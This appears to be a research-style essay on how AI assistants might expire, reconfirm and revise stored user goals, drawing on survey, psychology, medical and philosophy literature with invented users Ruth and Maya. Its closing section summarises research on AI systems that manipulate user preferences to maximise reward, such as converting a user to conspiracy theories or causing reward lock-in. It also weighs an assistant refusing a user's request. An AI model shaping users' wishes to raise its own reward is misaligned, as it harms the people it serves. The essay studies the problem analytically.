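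Consent to share bank data should also expire sooner than most stored goals, because an app the customer has forgotten may go on collecting her financial records. An assistant that keeps an outdated goal mostly makes poor suggestions.

### Good entries lost without notice

Even a perfectly calculated expiry date discards many goals that people still have. Entries expire when the probability that they are still true falls to the threshold, so the share of expiring entries that are still true equals the threshold. That share is a third with the 19-month date and two thirds with the seven-month date. The seven-month date discards more current goals because it is based on treating unwanted advice as twice as bad as missed advice, but the assistant would seem forgetful to most of the users affected.

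Users would also have to restore expired goals themselves. People seldom renew their recorded wishes unprompted, even when much more is at stake. *Critical appraisal of advance directives given by patients with fatal acute stroke* examined 35 directives and found that only two had been updated and reconfirmed. The oldest was 15 years old. Some were too recent to need a review (one was 19 days old), but cancelling all unreviewed directives would probably have removed some that still expressed what the patient wanted.

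In *Authorization or Annoyance*, Barratt, who works for the financial data company MX, makes a similar complaint about the US rule for bank data. She calls a 12-month limit for everyone a blunt instrument because it cuts off a budgeting tool that someone uses every day and may erase the history that makes the tool useful. She would let the limit depend on how people use a service. The CFPB had rejected a related idea, counting each payment a customer makes through an app as a renewal, because it wanted customers to see the full terms again.

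An assistant could adopt Barratt's suggestion more easily, since it has no legal terms to present. The promotion entry should get a new date if Ruth signs up for a management course in May, but not if the assistant merely looks up the entry.

Bank customers also have an advantage over Ruth because they can see when an app stops working. Some expired goals would be just as easy to notice. If an entry about eating less meat expires, the user will start getting recipes for beef stew and can correct the assistant. Ruth would be less likely to notice that her promotion entry had expired, because it would look the same to her as a month with no job openings.

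## Asking the user whether a goal still holds

When Ruth's promotion entry expires after 19 months, there is still a one in three chance that she wants the job. Instead of guessing, the assistant could ask her whether the goal still holds, which is called reconfirmation. But the question interrupts her, and her answer may be wrong.

### When a question is worth the interruption

An assistant that doesn't ask should take the cheaper of acting on the entry and ignoring it. With p as the persistence probability, and W and M as the costs of unwanted and missed advice:

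> expected loss without asking = the smaller of (1 − p) × W and p × M

If Ruth's answer is reliable, asking removes this loss, so it is worthwhile when the loss is greater than C, the harm of interrupting her. The table uses W = 1, M = 2 and the invented half-life of 12 months.

| Persistence probability | Age of the entry | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of ignoring | Most that a question can save |
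|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 months | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.33 | 19 months | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 28 months | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 40 months | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A question can help most when p, the probability that the goal still holds, is one third, because acting on the goal and ignoring it are then equally bad. The entry should also expire at that point, so if the system asks only once, the best time is the expiry date. A system that already has expiry dates could ask on that day instead of silently dropping the entry.

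Waiting that long isn't always wise, since the assistant may have given unwanted advice for months by then. If C is 0.25, asking becomes worthwhile once p falls below 0.75, which takes about five months. After 36 months, p is below 0.125 and the assistant does better to drop the goal without asking. If C is above 0.67, the assistant should never ask. These figures count only the benefit to one reply. The user's answer also improves later replies, so an assistant that follows this rule will ask too rarely about goals that come up often.

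The assistant's next action can matter more than the entry's age. One month after Ruth states her goal, asking her about it before suggesting a management course would save only 0.06. But for the agent that would enrol her and pay the fee, W is 20 and asking saves 1.12.

Regularly asking her about her peanut allergy would achieve very little. The assistant should keep avoiding peanuts unless it is almost certain that the allergy has gone, so if it is 98% sure the entry is still correct, asking saves at most 0.02.

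### A year of questions about one goal

An assistant could ask at fixed intervals, after a life event, or only when the goal would change a reply. To compare these schedules, suppose that Ruth states a career goal on 1 January and that it would change four replies, on 1 March, 1 May, 1 August and 1 November. Her child is born on 1 June, and for the next three months this doubles the rate at which she drops career goals. C is 0.25, Ruth answers truthfully, and the assistant stops asking once she says she no longer has the goal.

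If the assistant never asked the user, it would act on the entry all four times, because p never falls below 0.47. It would make 1.25 mistakes on average, all of them unwanted suggestions.

| Schedule | When the assistant asks | Average number of questions | Mistakes prevented | Saving after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months | April, July, October | 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
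| After the birth | July | 1 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Whenever the goal would change a reply | March, May, August, November | 3.3 | 1.25 | 0.43 |
| When the goal would change a reply and the expected loss is above 0.25 | August | 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

The last schedule saves the most because its only question comes when the entry is doubtful and the assistant is about to use it. Asking every three months prevents more mistakes, but it means asking in April, when there is still an 84% chance that Ruth has the goal. The ranking of the schedules depends on C. If questions hardly bother her, the assistant should ask whenever the goal would change a reply.

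Asking at fixed intervals looks worse for a user with many goals. An assistant that stores 20 goals and asks about each one every three months could ask her 60 questions between April and October, including questions about goals that never come up.

Asking after a life event works only if the assistant notices the event, and it misses every goal that fades without one. If the assistant asks Ruth a month after a birth, her answer may reflect a few exhausting weeks rather than the year ahead. But if it waited until September, it would prevent only 0.47 mistakes instead of 0.67, because it would ask too late to improve its August reply.

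### How far to trust a "yes"

The calculation so far assumes that users answer correctly, but they may not. Survey researchers have studied a similar problem because they often remind people of an earlier answer before asking about the present.

Because of a processing error, interviewers in a German survey wrongly told some households that they had been receiving a welfare benefit at the time of the previous interview. Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, studied 280 such households. Official records and the households' own earlier answers showed that they had not been receiving the benefit, but 64.3% did not correct the interviewer. The share was 80% among people whose benefit had stopped one to three months before the previous interview and 48% among those whose benefit had stopped at least 14 months before it. People who seemed bored or careless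 were no more likely to accept the error, so Eggs and Jäckle think people accepted it mainly because a complicated history is hard to remember.

The interviewer asked these people when the benefit had ended, without first asking them to confirm the reminder. The question presupposed the false claim, so they would have had to interrupt to correct it. An assistant that asks "How is your plan to become a manager going?" makes the same mistake.

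Direct questions can also draw out false agreement. In *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) analysed 67 interviews in which people explained how they had understood items in a draft questionnaire. Interviewers asked some people yes/no questions about a deliberately unlikely reading, such as whether they had been thinking of strangers' judgements. They asked others open questions, such as whose judgements they had pictured. The first group agreed to the unlikely readings more than five times as often as the second group volunteered them. Some of the difference may come from sincere agreement, because recognising a thought is easier than recalling it unprompted.

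The best evidence for a plain yes/no question comes from *Is that still the same?* (Jäckle and Eckman, 2016). Jäckle and Eckman compared several wordings in two British surveys and one German one, mostly on topics such as jobs, health and income. In the German survey, which had 1,325 participants in its second round, they could check some answers against official records. They found no sign that people said "yes" to be agreeable or to shorten the interview. People whose status had changed often misreported it, but such errors were not significantly more common when they were reminded of their earlier answer. When nothing had changed, people were more accurate with the reminder. Jäckle and Eckman recommend the wording "Is that still the case?".

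Their result concerns facts people know about themselves, such as whether they are employed, but Ruth may not know whether she still wants to be a manager. If her interest has faded slowly, "yes" is the easy answer, and it also keeps her from seeming inconsistent.

Suppose that 20% of users who have dropped a goal confirm it anyway, while everyone who still has the goal says yes. Then:

> p(still holds, given "yes") = p / (p + 0.2 × (1 − p))

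| Persistence probability before asking | Probability after a "yes" | Saving if answers are reliable | Saving with 20% false confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The best time to ask is still at the threshold, where a question loses only a fifth of its value. Questions about very old entries lose nearly all their value, because most of the people asked have dropped the goal and a fifth of those people will restore it by mistake. With C at 0.25, asking is worthwhile from about 6 to 27 months, rather than from 5 to 36.

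A "yes" also shouldn't make an entry count as new. If Ruth confirms her goal after a year, the probability that it still holds rises to 0.83, the same as for a three-month-old entry. A system that resets the entry's age to zero after every "yes" will give her answers too much weight.

The 20% is invented, and the true figure could be much higher with a bad question. If 64% of the users who had dropped a goal didn't correct the assistant, as happened with the German households and the false reminder, asking would not be worth a penalty of 0.25, however old the goal was.

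### "Still true?" or an open question

An open question, such as "What are you aiming for at work these days?", doesn't suggest an answer and can reveal a goal that the assistant hasn't stored. But Ruth might talk about her hours or a difficult colleague without mentioning the promotion, even if she still wants it.

That kind of omission can do more harm than false agreement. Suppose p is 0.5 and missed advice is twice as bad as unwanted advice. Suppose also that 70% of people who still have the goal mention it in reply to the open question, as do 5% of those who have dropped it. If the assistant ignores the goal whenever the user doesn't mention it, the expected loss is 0.33. If the assistant instead asks "Do you still want to be a manager?" and 20% of those who have dropped the goal say yes, the expected loss is 0.10. The open question would do better only if fewer than about 8% of people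 with the goal failed to mention it. If unwanted advice were twice as bad as missed advice, the two questions would do equally well.

The natural compromise is to ask the open question and follow it with the specific one if Ruth leaves the promotion out, although that may interrupt her twice. Other wordings have particular weaknesses:

| Wording | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| "How is your plan to become a manager going?" | It takes the goal for granted, so she has to contradict the assistant |
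| "Do you still want to be a manager?" | She may agree by default, and a bare yes or no leaves no room for "next year" |
| "Has your goal of becoming a manager changed?" | In the British surveys, some people said that their status had changed and then gave the same status as before |
| "Do you still want to be a manager, or has that changed?" | It is longer, and in Jäckle and Eckman's tests it worked much like "Is that still the case?" |
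| "What are you aiming for at work these days?" | She may leave out a goal that she still has |

For Ruth, adding a "not at the moment" option would probably help more than any other change to the wording. She may want the promotion after her leave, in which case both "yes" and "no" would mislead the assistant.

Some assistants let users review many entries on one page, which could ask for a yes or no beside each goal or ask users to tick the goals that still apply. *Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes*, a review of experiments, found that people endorse items 1.42 times as often in the yes/no format. A user who would tick half her goals on a list might say yes to about 71% of them in that format. Most researchers think the yes/no format makes people consider each item more carefully, but the review suggests that some of the extra endorsements may come from a tendency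 to agree. Few of the experiments could compare the answers with the truth. Yes/no is still the better choice for a designer whose main worry is losing current goals, since people can skip a tick box without deciding whether the goal still applies.

### Questions that change behaviour

Asking people whether they intend to do something can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which asking students about their intention to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. Across 116 tests, Wood and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviour, and among students.

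Later evidence points to a much smaller effect. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants and found an effect of 0.06. If half of a group would have done something anyway, an effect of 0.24 would raise the share to roughly 61%, and 0.06 would raise it to roughly 53%. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the effect was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. In the other 37, it was 0.09. Miles and colleagues also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, so the low figures are more believable.

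An assistant is therefore unlikely to do much harm, or much good, by asking Ruth whether she still wants to be a manager. The effect may be somewhat larger for goals such as getting fit. The five trials on physical activity gave an effect of 0.21, but all are older and they had fewer than 1,200 participants in total. If a user says she still wants to exercise and then goes for a run because she was asked, the assistant has partly produced the evidence that confirms its entry. A designer should be careful about treating a burst of activity just after a question as independent proof that the user still has the goal.

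Wood and colleagues found little support for one version of the idea that people act on their answers to seem consistent. In this version, people are avoiding cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against their own standards. The test was indirect, because it relied on ratings of how much discomfort each behaviour was likely to cause.

### Repeated questions about end-of-life treatment

Doctors who rely on advance directives also need to know whether a recorded wish still holds, so researchers have often asked patients more than once which treatments they would want near death, such as resuscitation or a ventilator.

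*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 articles, 24 of which had enough information to calculate how often choices stayed the same. In 17 of the 24, more than 70% of the preferences were stable. Seriously ill patients were more consistent than older adults without a serious illness. Preferences were also more stable among people with more education and people who had already planned their care with doctors or family. Wishes to refuse a treatment were more stable than wishes to receive one. Nine of the studies looked at changes in health and found no consistent relationship between them and changes in preference.

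*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), a more recent review of 25 studies with 5,711 patients, reached a different conclusion. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Low mood, distress, a recent hospital stay and a poor understanding of the illness were each linked to change in at least one study. In one study, patients with no clear preference at the start were the most likely to change, and those who wanted to die at home were the least likely.

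Some of the disagreement comes from how studies count change. Murali and colleagues count a patient as unstable if she changes even once, so each extra interview gives her another chance to be counted. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed rose by about seven percentage points with each extra interview, while the length of the study made no difference. If patients had a 15% chance of giving a different answer at each interview after the first, for whatever reason, 15% would have changed after two interviews and 62% after seven. Murali and colleagues may be right to take the pattern as a sign that preferences are highly changeable, but chance variation in the answers would produce it too.

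An assistant that asks often would face the same problem. If a user who still has a goal says "no" 5% of the time because she is having a bad day, asking every three months for three years gives a 46% chance of at least one mistaken "no". A system that deletes a goal at the first "no" would lose many goals that users still have. The assistant should archive the entry instead, and perhaps ask once more if the goal comes up again.

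People also report far less change when asked directly whether they have changed. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, followed members of two Dutch associations who had written down their wishes. Every 18 months, those who had been through an event such as an illness or a death in the family said whether it had altered their preferences. Between 97% and 98% said their preferences were the same or stronger. In one of the associations, only 1.2% to 1.6% of these people said their preferences had changed, yet 6% to 10% had altered their document or written a new one in the same period. Some may have been clarifying an unchanged wish, but the gap suggests that asking people whether an event changed their minds misses some changes. The members had joined an association concerned with the end of life,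 so their views were probably firmer than most people's.

*National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues) used surveys of older Americans from 2012 and 2018. As with career goals, a steady national average can hide many individual changes.

The medical parallel is weakest in what people are asked. Ruth only has to say what she wants now, whereas a healthy woman who says she would refuse a ventilator is predicting what she will want in a condition she has never been in, so projection bias can mislead her. Patients in these studies also usually choose from a short list of treatments, while people can revise an ambition in many ways. *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time* also notes that most participants in the research on older people were white and living at home in North America or Europe.

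Doctors turn to a written directive when the patient can no longer speak for herself, but an assistant uses a stored goal while the user is typing to it, so relying on an old answer is much harder to justify. Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to make decisions when they arise instead of relying on documents written long before. This is far easier when the decision is about seeking a promotion than when it is about using a ventilator.

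### Asking and answering in the same reply

Tests can discourage assistants from asking questions. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether assistants follow their memories too readily, includes cases in which a user's newer preference has replaced an older one, and its marking instructions define using the newer one as correct. In another part of the benchmark, a reply that fails to answer gets no marks for accuracy. Both rules are reasonable when the memory contains what the assistant needs, since a question would then waste the user's time. But when an entry is old and the user has said nothing since, a rule that penalises any reply without an answer would also penalise a sensible question.

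An assistant can avoid this conflict by answering the user's question and asking about the goal in the same reply. If Ruth asks in August which evening courses are worth taking, it could suggest one in management and one in her technical field, and ask whether she still hopes to become a manager. She gets something useful whether or not she replies, and the question is easy to answer because she is already thinking about her career. If she ignores it, the assistant shouldn't record her silence as a "yes", since people often leave a default unchanged without agreeing to it.

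## Telling a change of mind from a lapse

Maya, another invented user, told her assistant in March to stop her from ordering takeaway because she wanted to save money. One Friday evening in September, she asks it to order her a curry.

Her request is newer than the rule and conflicts with it, so a system that always follows the latest statement would delete the rule and place the order. But Maya made the rule for evenings like this one. If it disappears the first time she wants takeaway, it can never stop her. Her request could mean at least three things:

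- She has dropped the goal. The assistant should order the curry and retire the entry.
- She still has the goal and is failing at it. The assistant should keep the entry and remind her of it before doing anything else.
- She wants one exception. The assistant should order the curry and keep the entry.

Her request is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who ask for help avoiding takeaway are usually tempted by it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Maya still has the goal, and that in any week she has a 30% chance of asking for takeaway if she still has it and a 60% chance if she has dropped it. One request lowers the chance that she still has the goal to 67%. Requests in four separate weeks lower it to 20%, provided they are independent.

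### Signs that separate the three cases

| Sign | She has dropped the goal | She is failing at it | She wants one exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason she gives | "I got a pay rise" | "I've had an awful day" | "It's my sister's birthday" |
| What she wants at a calm moment | No rule | The rule | The rule |
| How she feels the next day | Content | Annoyed with herself | Content |
| What she says about the rule | "You can forget that now" | "I know, but order it anyway" | "Just tonight" |

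These signs are plausible, but they are untested as a set, and each can mislead. The pay rise is informative only because Maya set the rule to save money. If the assistant stored the rule without her reason, it could not tell that the pay rise mattered, so it should save the reason along with the goal.

A craving changes what people ask for. The office workers in the snack experiment chose unhealthy food more often when they were hungry, even though the food would arrive a week later. So what Maya says about takeaway in a calm moment, such as after lunch on Sunday, is better evidence of her goal than what she says at seven on a Friday evening.

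What she says about the rule itself is usually the best evidence, because a request like "order me a curry" shows only what she wants for dinner. But someone who is failing at a goal may say "just tonight" every Friday, so after several such exceptions the assistant has reason to raise the matter at a quieter time. Regret is the least reliable of the four signs, because people also feel it when they give up a goal permanently.

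### How people let go of goals

Psychologists use the term "action crisis" for the conflict over whether to continue with a goal or give it up. *Goal Disengagement in Emerging Adulthood* (Brandstätter and Herrmann, 2016) describes how repeated setbacks and increasing doubts can lead to one, even in a highly committed person. A user in an action crisis may tell her assistant on Monday that she is giving up, then ask for a training plan on Wednesday, and she may be sincere both times.

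People who are starting to give up a goal can also seem more enthusiastic about it at first. Kappes and Schattke (2022), in *You have to let go sometimes*, describe a theory by the psychologist Eric Klinger in which people who meet an obstacle first try harder and want the goal more. If the obstacle remains, they become angry, then sad and resigned, and finally commit themselves to something new. If Klinger is right, a sudden burst of activity does not always mean that a goal is secure. Kappes and Schattke add that some people give up abruptly while others waver for a long time, and that there is little research on how the process unfolds.

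In *Choosing to lose it*, Holding, Moore and colleagues (2022) tracked people who were already letting go of a personal goal. One study surveyed 510 university students four times over an academic year, and the other followed 446 American adults. People made more progress in letting go if they identified with the decision than if they felt forced into it. For example, a student who no longer wants a medical career should find it easier to give it up than one whose parents have told him to be realistic.

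Holding and colleagues also proposed that after deciding to quit a goal, people can have an "inaction crisis", in which they regret quitting and think of returning. An assistant should therefore be slower to delete a goal when the user says "everyone tells me to drop it" than when she says "I don't want it any more". It should not shame her into keeping or dropping a goal.

People can stop working on a goal and still care about it. Kappes and Schattke report that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, more than a quarter of the participants in one study had stopped pursuing a goal or were unsure about continuing, but said they still cared about their goals. Other researchers found more stress, depression and anxiety among people with a larger share of "frozen" goals, which they had stopped working on but still wanted.

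An experiment by Mayer and Freund, which Kappes and Schattke also describe, compared people who temporarily shelved one of two conflicting goals with people who gave one up for good. Those who gave one up expected and felt more regret. So Maya's annoyance on Saturday morning doesn't prove that she still has her goal, although regretting a curry is different from regretting the end of an ambition.

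People who shelved a goal and people who gave it up for good both came to value it less. Those who shelved it and later returned to it had devalued it only slightly, while those who shelved it and never returned had devalued it about as much as those who gave it up. An assistant might therefore learn more by asking how much a goal still matters than by asking whether the user is working on it.

### Whether giving up does people good

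Carsten Wrosch and other psychologists distinguish two abilities that help when a goal is out of reach: withdrawing effort and commitment from it, and finding a new goal to pursue. According to *The interpersonal benefits of goal adjustment capacities*, letting go of an unreachable goal spares people repeated failure and frees their energy for other things.

Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, combined results from 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. Action crises were moderately correlated with letting go (0.36). The correlations with health and well-being were smaller:

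| Outcome | Correlation with letting goals go | Correlation with taking up new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, such as depression and anxiety | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| Well-being, such as life satisfaction | −0.03 (could be chance) | 0.26 |
| Physical and social impairment | 0.16 | −0.15 (could be chance) |

People who let goals go were slightly less distressed but no happier, and they had slightly more physical and social problems. People who took up new goals did best. Most of these results compare people who generally let go easily with people who don't, so they can't show that dropping a particular goal helps. Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality. Still, it is no reason for an assistant to treat every abandoned goal as a failure to prevent. If Ruth loses interest in management and asks about a technical course, help with the course may do her more good than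 reminders about the promotion.

Encouragement can also hurt someone who is having doubts. In an experiment by Light and Chodos (2022), 301 adults thought of a goal they were pursuing, considering, or thinking of giving up. Some then imagined a friend cheerfully asking how it was going and saying that it would turn out well. Light and Chodos also followed first-year students preparing for health careers over an academic year. Across the two studies, people in an action crisis, meaning they were torn between pursuing a goal and giving it up, reacted more negatively to support, though their positive reactions were no weaker. Among the students who received support, those in crisis had more depressive symptoms. An assistant that cheerfully asks about marathon training could have the same effect on a runner who is close to quitting.

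### Which self has authority

Suppose Maya's change of mind is genuine. Some philosophers would still ask whether her wish in September automatically cancels her wish in March.

The usual answer is that Maya can withdraw the rule, because she is a competent adult who made it for her own benefit, and she is the one who will eat the meal and pay for it. In *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), the philosopher Derek Parfit accepts that most people think someone of sound mind can always release you from a promise you made to her. The exceptions are cases in which something clouds her judgment. If a smoker asks you never to give him cigarettes, you needn't give him one when he begs, because addiction is affecting what he asks for.

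Parfit then describes a case with no clouded judgment. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates and, as a socialist, intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. In middle age he does ask. Parfit argues that his wife might reasonably feel bound to refuse. The argument runs roughly as follows:

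1. What matters in being the same person over time is psychological connection, such as memories, intentions and character, and this is a matter of degree.
2. If the connections become weak enough, it makes sense to speak of a later self.
3. Only the person who received a promise can release someone from it.
4. The young man regarded his ideals as essential to him, so when they are gone, the self who received the promise is gone too.

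Parfit claims only that this view of identity makes the wife's refusal more plausible, not that it proves she is right.

Beck (1989, *Parfit and the Russians*) replies that the argument undermines itself. If the middle-aged man is too different from his younger self to release his wife from the promise, then the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance, because nobody can bind another person with a promise. The wife has also changed over some twenty years, so by the same reasoning she may no longer be bound. And the husband has kept many of his memories and traits, which should leave him with at least some power to release her.

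Beck's reply is even stronger in Maya's case. The Russian nobleman's promise benefits peasants, who would lose something if he broke it, whereas Maya's rule affects only Maya. If she has become a different person since March, her earlier self had no right to decide what she eats now, and if she is the same person, she can change her mind. Six months and a pay rise are unlikely to have made her a different person. Parfit's cigarette example is a better guide than his nobleman example, because the question is whether something is impairing Maya's judgment on Friday evening.

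Other philosophers have asked how one person should choose when her values change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes giving a weight to each of a person's past, present and future selves and averaging their values accordingly. He explains in the blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that he wrote the book after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child, and came to see himself as a collective of selves with different values.

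Suppose the Maya of March rates tonight's curry at −5, tonight's Maya at +3 and next week's Maya at −1. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the total is +1, so she should have the curry. If next week's Maya would regret it badly and rate it at −6, the total is −0.5 and she should not. The expected regret changes the result, since the old rule counts the same in both cases.

The main difficulty is that whoever sets the weights can decide the result. Pettigrew is also describing how a person might choose for herself, which is quite different from an assistant setting the weights and then overruling Maya.

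In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers choices that change the chooser's preferences. For example, you might know that you would prefer to be single if you married, and to be married if you stayed single. He concludes that when you judge a life, you should ignore what you would have thought of it if you had chosen a different one. On this view, if Maya took up cooking and came to enjoy it, it would not matter that she would have hated the idea had she kept ordering takeaway. This does not settle how much weight to give the wish she actually had in March.

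### Rules made in advance for a crisis

A person can also deliberately give her earlier wish authority over a later one. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore his pleas to be untied. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* cites the social theorist Jon Elster, among others, on similar contracts in health care. The case for self-binding assumes that a person can foresee a state in which she will judge badly, that the state will pass, and that her earlier instruction reflects what she wants more faithfully than what she will say at the time.

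The obvious reply is that somebody has to establish that her judgment is impaired, because otherwise one competent wish is overriding another. According to the same paper, these contracts are usually meant to be enforced even though the patient is probably still legally competent, for example when a person with an addiction has a craving.

Psychiatry has put the idea into practice with self-binding directives, in which people with conditions such as bipolar disorder consent in advance to compulsory treatment during a crisis. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a patient can't revoke a directive in the circumstances for which she wrote it. A member of the treatment team also signs it, which gives the patient a chance to discuss it with someone first.

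*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes a further safeguard, under which clinicians would use the directive to help assess whether the patient can still make decisions about treatment, and could enforce it only if they found that she could not. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* reports that the main concern about using directives early in an episode is making sure that the patient has lost this ability.

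There is little evidence on how well self-binding directives work in practice. The Netherlands has regulated them since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that few people complete one and that compulsory care rarely relies on them. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives* surveyed people with bipolar disorder partly because little was known about patients' views.

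An assistant has much weaker grounds than a psychiatrist for holding a user to an earlier instruction. Wanting a curry on a Friday doesn't mean Maya has lost mental capacity, and an assistant isn't qualified to assess capacity. It also has less power to enforce the instruction, since she can easily order the curry herself. By default, it should remind her of the rule once and then do as she asks.

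If she wants something stricter, she could decide in advance how the rule can end, for example by telling the assistant in March that any cancellation should take effect the next day. If she then cancels the rule on Friday evening because she is hungry, she can still change her mind before it ends on Saturday. If she has really dropped the goal, she only misses one curry. This delay would suit rules about spending or gambling, but not a rule that could keep a user from urgent help.

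### When help keeps a goal alive

An assistant can also influence the wishes it is trying to follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might have learned that soothing her worries about health pleases her more than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up eating badly and be truly satisfied, although the prospect might have horrified her at the start.

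Carroll and colleagues extend a standard model in which an AI system takes one action after another and receives a reward for each. In their version, the person's state of mind determines the reward, and the system's actions can change that state. Designers then have to choose whose judgment the system should try to satisfy. Three of the options are:

> initial reward = the sum, over all steps, of the score given by the person as she was at the start
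>
> real-time reward = the sum, over all steps, of the score given by the person as she is at that step
>
> final reward = the sum, over all steps, of the score given by the person as she is at the end

In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he came to believe in them. Showing him the first one scores −100 and makes him a believer, so each one after that scores +100. The total over three steps is +100, so a system maximising real-time reward would convert him.

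Using the initial reward can still leave the system with an incentive to influence Bob, even though later changes in him can't change how it is scored. If Bob is already a believer at the start and later loses interest by chance, the system does best by converting him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because once locked in, he may sincerely say he wants more of the same.

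An assistant that always served the goal Maya stated in March would be using something like the initial reward. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options in all and find problems with every one. Applied to Maya, five of them would work roughly like this:

| Whose judgment counts | What the assistant would aim for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maya in March | No takeaway, whatever she says later | It can lock her into a goal or make her miserable |
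| Maya at each moment | Her satisfaction at the time | It rewards making her easier to please |
| Maya at the end | Her approval in retrospect | It ignores objections she had along the way |
| Maya as she would have developed without the assistant | The goals she would have reached by herself | It gives up on helping her to improve on them, and can still lead to harmful influence |
| Every version of Maya | Only what they all consider at least as good as having no assistant | It may leave the assistant nothing to do |

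The last option is demanding, but it fits the single reminder well. In March, Maya would have preferred a reminder to no help. In September, she loses a few seconds and still gets her curry. Refusing to order would fail the test if, in September, Maya thought she would be better off without an assistant.

Helping a user achieve a goal can also lead them to abandon it. In another of their examples, an assistant motivates Derek to achieve his ambition of becoming a poet, but he then finds that he dislikes the life. A system that still used his original judgment would keep encouraging him. Similarly, Ruth could get her promotion, hate the new job and still receive advice on getting promoted again.

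These results concern systems that learn to maximise a reward. An assistant that only retrieves stored goals has no such incentive, but it can create a similar loop by accident. Suppose Maya stops trying to avoid takeaway in July but doesn't tell the assistant, which still suggests something to cook each evening. She often accepts because the recipe is there and she has the ingredients. The assistant counts each acceptance as evidence that she still wants to avoid takeaway, so the suggestions continue.

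The error can be large. Suppose users who still have the goal accept 80% of such suggestions and users who have dropped it accept 60%, but the assistant assumes that users who have dropped it accept only 20%. It starts with a 50% chance that Maya still has the goal. She then accepts six of ten suggestions, as expected of someone who has dropped it. The assistant should lower the chance that she still has the goal to 26%, but its wrong assumption leads it to raise the chance to 94%.

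The assistant could reduce the error by giving little weight to behaviour that it prompted. Maya asking for a recipe unprompted is better evidence than her accepting a suggested one. The assistant could also leave out its suggestions on a few randomly chosen evenings and compare her behaviour on those evenings with her behaviour on the others. Users would need to know about this and be able to turn it off. The comparison would be a poor method for a goal such as staying sober, where a missed reminder could do serious harm. It would also measure only what Maya does without help, and someone who asked for help in March may still want the goal even if she can't manage it alone.
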